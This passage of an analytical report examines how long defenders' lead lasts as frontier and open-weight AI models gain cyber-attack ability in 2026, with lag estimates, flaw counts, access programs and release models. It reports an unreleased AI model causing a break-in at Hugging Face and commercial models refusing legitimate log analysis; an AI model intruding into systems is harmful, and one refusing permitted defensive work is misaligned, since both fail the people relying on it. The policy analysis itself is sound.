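Several headlines about the Linux run are misleading. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds in its subtitle that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had patched nearly all of them and that a third were already public when the search began.

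The figures in Radar Digital support neither conclusion. By the end of ten days of searching and analysis, OpenAI had drafted 948 patches. The kernel had accepted fixes for 61 of the flaws (about 6%), another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were discussing 299 in public. The "third" is 299 out of 948, or 32%. This was the share after the search, and it partly reflects independent work by Linux developers.

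The 299 could include flaws that others had raised before the run, flaws that others found during it, and flaws that people began discussing because OpenAI reported them. If others found most of them independently, OpenAI's private knowledge of them was worth little, because other searchers are already finding many of the same flaws. If OpenAI's reports started most of the discussions, the figure mainly measures how quickly the maintainers responded. Comparing the date of the first public message about each flaw with the date OpenAI's agents flagged it would largely separate these cases.

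If the three groups don't overlap, they add up to 403 flaws. The other 545 had no fix, no patch in preparation and no public discussion, so they are the ones an attacker would most want to steal.

### Two searches of Firefox

Firefox offers a second comparison between models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was over ten times the number from Firefox 148, so the older model, Opus 4.6, had found at most 27. The increase is larger than the one on Linux, but some of it could come from a bigger search, since Anthropic doesn't report that the two searches had equal budgets.

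In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more Firefox flaws, with a reproducible test for each. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity and began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The earlier 271 flaws were not limited to high-severity ones, so the drop to 81 doesn't show that Firefox was running out of flaws. Mozilla's large clean-up in the spring had left dozens of serious flaws behind, or programmers had added new ones since. Bot Mutiny passes on a report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 159, nine versions after the first clean-up, so there was plenty of new code to search.

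### Why memory flaws come first

Many of the best-known flaws AI has found are memory-safety flaws, including the one Big Sleep found in SQLite and a 23-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. In such a flaw, the program reads or writes memory it should not touch, for example past the end of the space set aside for an image. The program often then crashes, and testing tools can stop it at the exact moment of the bad access, so the agent gets a clear result when it tests a guess. It can test thousands of guesses overnight, discard the ones that cause no fault and give people only the rest.

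Older automated testing depends on the same signal. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for failures, but setting one up for a large project takes skilled work. OpenAI reports that Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a full fuzzing lab in less than a day, which they would expect to take at least several weeks by hand.

Logic and authorization flaws don't give such a clear signal. If a clinic's website shows one patient another patient's blood test, nothing crashes, because the program is doing what its faulty code tells it to do. The server's log records an ordinary page view. To recognise the flaw, the agent has to know that patients may see only their own results, while nurses may see those of everyone on their ward. Often nobody has written that rule down. An agent that has to guess the rule will miss some flaws and raise false alarms, which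 a person who knows the clinic has to sort out. This helps explain why even Semgrep's purpose-built system scored only 53–61% on authorization flaws.

AI can find logic flaws when there is a precise rule to test against. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Accepting a forged certificate may not crash the program, but published standards define which certificates it must reject, so an agent can test for the mistake. The Linux run had an equally clear test, which was whether an ordinary account became an administrator.

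Published counts therefore over-represent flaws that a machine can confirm, and they are poor evidence of how common other flaws are. A bank may benefit from hundreds of fixes to its browsers and servers while its own payment software still lets one customer see another's account. If the bank wants AI to find such flaws, it should first write down who may do what, in a form that a computer can test.

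### Do repeated searches run dry?

A short lead can protect defenders permanently only if serious flaws run out. The evidence so far is mixed, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in the software.

Small, carefully maintained programs may have few flaws left that current models can find. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched it. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, which is known for its security, and got several dozen findings for under $20,000.

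The Linux kernel is much larger and changes constantly, and its flaw counts are still rising. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports around 500 flaws per release at version 6.9, roughly 1,200 at version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 at version 7.2. However, more people are searching, and with more models, which can raise the count even while the number of remaining flaws shrinks. TechSpot (2026) credits the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws across major open-source projects.

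The cost per flaw isn't decisive either, because OpenAI changed the model between July and October. On Linux the cost fell from $3,095 in July to $1,279 in October, whereas a shrinking supply of flaws should have raised it.

A better test would run the same model on the same version of the code twice, independently, and count how many flaws both runs find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way:

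estimated total = (flaws in run 1 × flaws in run 2) ÷ flaws found in both

Suppose the first run finds 200 flaws and the second finds 150. If 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000, of which the two runs have found 320. If 120 appear in both, the estimated total is only 250, and the runs have already found 230. The method tends to underestimate the total because both runs find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The estimate also covers only flaws that the model used can find, and a stronger model may find many more, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox.

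A defender only has to remove the flaws that its rival's next model will be able to find, which is a smaller job than finding every flaw. It could estimate its progress by testing the repaired code with a model like the one it expects the rival to have. If that model still finds serious flaws at a modest cost, so will the rival.

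## Estimating how long the lead lasts

A defender who repairs code against a rival's next model needs to know roughly when that model will arrive. The usual way to estimate this is to look at past delays. A tester takes a new open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between the two releases:

capability lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model it matches

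The closed model's developer had it before releasing it, so the developer's own lead is longer than the measured one. The maker of an open-weight model often sells access through its website before releasing the weights, but an attacker who wants to run the model unobserved has to wait for the weights. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

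### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models in this way, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It used 70 short tasks: 18 suited to technical people with little security knowledge, 25 at apprentice level, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

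The cyber ranges gave a longer lag. Each model normally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier of cyber ability, so V4-Pro must have lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this range. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore fits the best open-weight model better than it fits open-weight models in general.

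AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters for a forecast because better software around the model might solve the planning problem without a new model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI measured. In internal tests, it had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

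The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' list prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

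An attacker could make about 71 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra runs help a lot when attacking many easy targets but much less against a hard one, since V4-Pro may stall at the same point every time.

AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before that jump, and a larger advance could take longer to copy.

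### Did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview in time?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between August 7 and November 7. AISI's Andrew Strait gave a similar estimate in June, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

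Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading models in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 gained full control on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so K3 was about five months behind on this test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage scenarios, which closed models had begun to solve in early 2026, but it solved none of the harder challenges on real systems.

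The evidence on GLM-5.3 is divided. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and would benefit commercially if people believed that unrestricted rivals are dangerous. But Epoch AI's tests support them on at least one task. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working exploits. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

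Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Together, these results suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview but has not matched it, which is consistent with the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

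Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did catch up, at least on simulated networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defenses than the older ones. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June, so K3.1 Pro has very probably reached Mythos Preview's level at this kind of attack too. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

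| Open-weight model | Weights due | Days after April 7 | Had it matched Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | 111 | No, on exploits or ranges |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 28 | 143 | Nearly, on building exploits; no, on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | 211 | Very probably, on ranges |

The forecast therefore held, but only just, since 211 days is a few days short of seven months. Measured against Mythos 5 instead, K3.1 Pro's lag was between four and a little over five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". But one jump and one successful forecast are too little evidence to plan on the next lag falling in the same range.

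So many critical flaws became public in the second half of October that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The timing fits the forecast, but it doesn't show that anyone used an open-weight model to find those flaws, because defenders with closed models were also searching hard in the same months.

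### Why different tests give different lags

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, which was only about two months older. That benchmark alone would suggest a lag of two months at most, while Epoch AI's index gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The estimates may differ because CyberGym barely separates strong models, several of which score within about two points of each other.

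*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all models, old and new, with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. If no open-weight model yet matches the best closed models on a very hard new test, the lag has not yet ended, and the tester can report only its minimum length.

General comparisons of AI models are a poor guide to how long a cyber lead lasts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar on cyber to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It therefore lagged by six months overall and four months in cyber. An official who read only the general comparison would have expected defenders to have two more months than they did.

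### The lag between American developers

OpenAI needed much less time than the open-weight developers. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. GPT-5.5 did not fully match the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received.

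By July the order on that range had reversed, with GPT-5.6 Sol getting the best result, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. OpenAI was ahead sooner on some benchmarks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on June 23 that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key tests, in the same month Mythos 5 came out. The lag between the two companies was therefore between a few weeks and about three months, depending on which ability is used to judge a match.

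So Anthropic was alone with this level of ability for three months at most, while the public waited about seven for an open-weight equal.

### What shortens a lag

Theft could end a lag immediately, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the same model as its developer. If the theft happens 20 days after defenders get the model, the lag for that thief is 20 days, regardless of what AISI has measured for everyone else. Public measurements can't include such cases because a stolen model has no release date.

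Someone who steals a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so it needs a cluster of specialised chips. Closed developers rarely publish model sizes, but their models are probably large too. A state intelligence service could get the machines more easily than a small criminal group could. Open-weight models have the same hardware requirement, but a criminal can rent access to one from any company that hosts it.

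Access to a model is easier to steal than its weights. Someone might steal a password from an approved partner, or an employee might share an account. This access is also easier to lose, because the developer keeps the weights, may notice unusual use, and can close the account. But a short intrusion can be enough, because OpenAI's October search of Linux took only ten days, including analysis. Each organisation that receives a model early adds accounts that someone could steal.

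Distillation, or training one model on another model's answers, saves the follower much of the work of discovery, but it probably passes on some skills better than others. Public versions of closed models refuse most advanced attack work, so a model trained on their answers gets many examples of good programming and few finished exploits. This may be why Kimi K3 did passably on a cyber range but did not gain full control on any of the ExploitBench flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak exploit results.

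Known training methods can bring fast gains without a new base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training, which included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It came out 99 days after Kimi K3. A forecaster who waits for news of a very large new training run could miss both releases.

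Better software around a model can also let an older model do a newer one's work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues for assessing the whole system, including the model, its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen sells cyber services, but its argument fits the benchmark results, in which a purpose-built pipeline often mattered more than the choice of model. Axios reported that the startup AISLE claimed in June that its agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests. If that is right, the lag for a well-organised attacker is shorter than the lag between the models alone.

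### What lengthens a lag

A shortage of computing power is the most obvious constraint on Chinese developers. Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. K3.1 Pro appeared only four months later, which suggests that the shortage slows Chinese developers but does not stop them.

Developers can also lengthen the lag by delaying a release or trying to limit a model's hacking skills. Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with a lag of several months. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. If the removal had worked well, K3.1 Pro should have done worse on AISI's ranges than its general ability would suggest, yet it matched Mythos 5. It might have done better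 still with the data, or a model good enough at programming and long tasks may need little specialised hacking data. If the second explanation is right, only withholding the weights would make much difference.

Faster progress at the frontier has a less certain effect. A big jump gives followers more to copy, which should take longer. But followers also learn that the jump is possible, and the closed model's answers may help them match it.

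### Why the same lag can mean a wider gap

To measure how much more the leading model can do, rather than how many months ahead it is, AISI uses the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that a model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate, for 80% reliability, was 4.7 months, Help Net Security reports. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

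If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, their horizon is

open-weight horizon = frontier horizon ÷ 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the horizon doubles every four months and the lag stays at four months.

| Date | Frontier model | Open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 months later | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
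| 12 months later | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |

The open-weight model's horizon is always half the frontier model's, but the gap between them grows from 4 hours of work to 32, so the range of tasks that only the frontier model can do gets wider. If the doubling time also falls while the lag stays at four months, the frontier model's horizon becomes more than twice the open-weight model's.

By the same formula, the lag can shrink without open-weight models gaining in relative ability, if the horizon starts doubling faster. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2025 lag of about eight months (the middle of AISI's range) gave frontier models 3.3 times the horizon of open-weight ones. At the same doubling time, the mid-2026 lag of about 5.5 months would reduce that ratio to 2.25. But if the horizon now doubles every 3.2 months, the ratio is still 3.3.

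Which measure to use depends on the decision. A vendor with a list of flaws that Mythos Preview found in April should look at the lead in months, because any model that matches Mythos Preview's April level can find many of them. A state that wants to know whether it can still do things its rivals can't should look at the ratio and the difference in hours.

### From lag to head start

The head start is the lag minus the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. The table below applies AISI's range of lags to three hypothetical defenders, counting each month as 30 days. The middle figure of 100 days for a fix is close to the usual time in public disclosure programs. The other figures for the defenders are assumptions.

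| Days | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 210 | 165 | 120 |
| Find and confirm | 14 | 30 | 45 |
| Fix and release | 45 | 100 | 120 |
| Install | 14 | 30 | 180 |
| **Head start** | **137** | **5** | **−225** |

In the middle case, the work takes up nearly the whole lag. A negative result means attackers with an equal model have that many days to find the flaw before the defender's machines are safe.

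The head start depends more here on how fast the defender installs updates than on the exact lag. In the middle case, increasing the lag from 120 days to 210 raises the head start by 90 days, from −40 to 50. Increasing the installation time from 14 days to 180 cuts it by 166 days, from 21 to −145. A hospital that doesn't know how long its updates take would learn more about its head start from measuring that than from a better forecast of Chinese AI.

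The middle defender also has almost no margin for delay or theft. If it gets the model 60 days after the first partners do, its head start falls from 5 days to −55 days. If a rival steals the weights on day 20, the defender's head start against that rival is −140 days.

For attackers who study published fixes, there may be no lag left. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since about the end of August 2026, and Lee's test shows that it can build exploits from Firefox fixes before users receive them. In the invented image-library case, the fix became public on May 10 and had reached nine in ten machines by June 28. An attacker who needed one day to turn the fix into an exploit would have 48 days to use it on machines without the fix, even if no attacker had a model that could find the flaw unaided.

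OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, one will match it between early March and early June 2027. Hundreds of Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in October still had no fix. To give users 30 days to install the fixes before early March, maintainers would have to release them by about February 3.

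## Choosing who gets the model first

A developer whose model leads at finding flaws has five main choices about access, and it can combine them.

| Choice | Example from 2026 | Who can search with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in-house | GPT-6 Astra, before its September release | The developer's own staff |
| Give it to a few large vendors | Mythos Preview in April | About 50 organisations |
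| Admit vetted defenders in tiers | OpenAI's Daybreak from August | Anyone who passes the checks |
| Sell it with safeguards | Anthropic's Fable 5 in June | Any customer, within the limits of the filters |
| Publish the weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro in November | Anyone with the hardware |

Keeping a model in-house prevents misuse by customers, but vendors then hear only about the flaws the developer chooses to look for. The model can also do harm before anyone outside has it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra after tests showed critical hacking ability. By then, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI research model had already been the main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face.

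The same incident showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, a model running with reduced safeguards. The commercial models it tried first had full safeguards and refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

### How Project Glasswing chose

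Anthropic named twelve launch partners in April 2026, including itself. The others were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. All twelve are American. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

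In May, Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that the program gave the "most systemically important" defenders an advantage in the meantime. About 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners are selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

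On October 6, Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with three tiers that organisations apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
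| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier. Until October, the verification program covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so independent researchers could not get a Mythos model through it until 182 days after the launch partners did. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 29 days later, so researchers who waited for this route missed most of the lead over open-weight models.

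### How OpenAI's program differs

OpenAI opened its two Daybreak tiers to individuals as well as organisations in August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue removes the filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the refusals Sol learned in training. Sol completed 2.0% of the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's test with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue therefore helps with code review and incident response but hardly at all with building an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Defenders who need to build one need Daybreak Red, which includes the specially trained cyber models. Approved individuals can get Red access, whereas Anthropic reserves its exploit-writing tier for organisations.

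OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber even more narrowly. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that a few selected Red customers would get it first and the rest over the following weeks. A few weeks can matter, since OpenAI's own search of Linux took ten days. Shao also describes Google's Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber filters.

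OpenAI also reaches organisations that could not run such a model themselves. In its partner program, security firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), customers get the findings and repairs, but only the partner has access to the model. A hospital without a security team may gain more from this than from its own account, if it can pay the consultants.

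### Who came late, and what they obtained

Organisations outside Project Glasswing spent its first two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some gained access in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among them. Everyone else could buy Fable 5 a week later, but it passed some risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to affect some legitimate security work.

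Allied states were not guaranteed access. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, says that only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 in September. If so, the restriction probably did not last, because Anthropic's October rules accept a British testing accreditation as proof of competence.

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so rival banks started later. One bank in the program used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Unlike a browser fix, which protects everyone who installs it, stopping that transfer did nothing for other banks' customers.

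Starting in April, small open-source projects could apply through a separate Anthropic scheme. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits are of limited use to volunteers with no time to deal with the results, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

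Small hospitals and local governments can apply for Defense Access, but most can't qualify for the Red Team tier, which requires a named team of testers with professional certificates, published work or a past test report. Chinese and Russian firms have no official way to get access, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in those countries. They still receive the fixes to shared software such as Linux and Firefox, and Chinese firms have strong models of their own.

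### Widely used software first, or the least protected first?

The case for starting with large vendors is that one repair protects many people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village clinic gets the update even if it has never heard of Project Glasswing. Large vendors also have engineers who can check findings and release patches, whereas small organisations often lack such staff.

A short list is also easier to guard. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing control of an account. The chance of at least one loss in six months is then 26% with 50 members and 70% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, losses would be routine, and the developer would have to rely on spotting misuse quickly.

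Critics can reply that this order first protects the launch partners, which already had some of the world's best security teams. Several partners also sell security products, so early access gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. Axios points out that selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

Vendors' repairs don't reach the clinic's own booking system or an old scanner that no longer gets updates. Each published fix also helps attackers target organisations that install updates slowly.

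I expect the argument for prioritizing large vendors to be strongest in the first weeks, when access is scarcest and a few programs account for most of the shared risk. It weakens with each vendor added, because each has fewer users than the last and the clinic's own software still hasn't been searched for flaws.

### *The Oracle's Gambit*: letting defenders go first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, played in weekly rounds.

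1. The developer commits to a window. The defender gets the new model at once, and the attacker gets it when the window ends. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides throughout.
2. Each week, each side attempts one step. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit or, once the patch is out, work backwards from the patch.
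3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on that side's model.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can do damage every week, in proportion to the share of machines without the patch. Full installation takes nine weeks.

Landolt and colleagues work out the best play for both sides by starting from the last week and reasoning backwards. The developer then picks the window with the highest payoff:

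developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

The defender loses a public release because it has more steps to complete. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the probabilities from the paper and leaving out the route through the patch, gives these averages:

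| Who has which model | Patch released after | Exploit ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, the attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. The patch comes before the exploit when the defender alone has the model.

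For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window for defenders was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. In the two-flaw case, attacks were about a fifth less frequent than under a public release. Landolt and colleagues repeated the one-flaw calculation 150 times for each of four successive model releases, varying the success probabilities at random. Early release to defenders was the best option in 80% to 95% of the runs.

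That percentage is not the probability that early release is right. GPT-5.1 estimated the success probabilities from benchmark results while playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The draws vary the probabilities by as much as those five sets of estimates differed. Five human experts might make fewer of the same mistakes than one model playing five roles, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

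The direction of the result also depends little on those estimates. In this game, early access improves the defender's odds and leaves the attacker's unchanged, so it can't hurt the defender. The benefit must still exceed the harm from delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had no public data. They set that harm at 0.05 a week, on a scale where one exploit against wholly unpatched machines does 1 unit of damage a week. They chose the value from a range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. For Mythos Preview, having some window was better than having none at every value they examined, though the best length changed.

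Two of the game's simplifications matter more for choosing members. First, the attacker can get the new model only from this developer, so no competitor can cut the defenders' head start short, as GPT-5.5 largely did within weeks of Mythos Preview. Second, the game has only one defender, so it supports giving defenders a head start but can't help choose between, for example, Microsoft and a hospital.

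### *Who Does Withholding Delay?*: the defenders left outside

Commey's model compares how long attackers and defenders without early access take to get an equally capable AI model elsewhere. Attackers can get one by theft, through a middleman or from a foreign developer. In the baseline, skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average and excluded defenders need 1.43, so restricting access delays those defenders about four and a half months longer than the attackers it is meant to stop.

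This doesn't make open release better, because opportunistic criminals have almost no other way to get such a model and would gain nearly all of its benefit from a release. Commey therefore compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defenders-first window followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions.

A window protects a defender only if the defender puts its protection in place before attackers get an equal model and before the window closes:

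chance of success = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With all times in years, *μ* is one divided by the defender's average time, *λ* is one divided by the attackers' average time, and *τ* is the length of the window. The table applies the formula to the 168-day window from *The Oracle's Gambit*. The 4.8 and 12.6 months are Commey's baseline values, and 5.5 months is the middle of AISI's range for open-weight models.

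| Defender's average time | Attackers need 12.6 months | Attackers need 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 58% | 47% |
| 12 months | 30% | 24% |

Choosing a slow defender does more harm here than facing a fast attacker. Against attackers who need 5.5 months, a slow defender's chance of success could never exceed 31%, however long the developer waited.

Commey tested the four policies on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defenders-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares describe the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities. For controlled access, the share rose to 32.3% with wider ranges of assumptions and fell to 7.7% with narrower ones. Nobody has measured the main inputs, such as how long a small defender takes to turn access into working protection.

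The model also assumes that attackers and excluded defenders get their substitutes independently, but an open-weight release such as Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches both on the same day. Whoever can put it to use faster then has the advantage, and a skilled intelligence service will usually be faster than a county hospital. Excluded defenders may therefore be worse off than their average wait suggests.

### Access that another state can withdraw

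On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. Fable returned to users abroad on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

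In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use this episode to argue that the strongest models are becoming part of a country's cyber defense, yet a foreign government can withdraw them within days. Attackers are less affected, because they can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts. Few countries can afford to train a competitive model of their own, so most will remain dependent on foreign ones. France's president similarly warned in public that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

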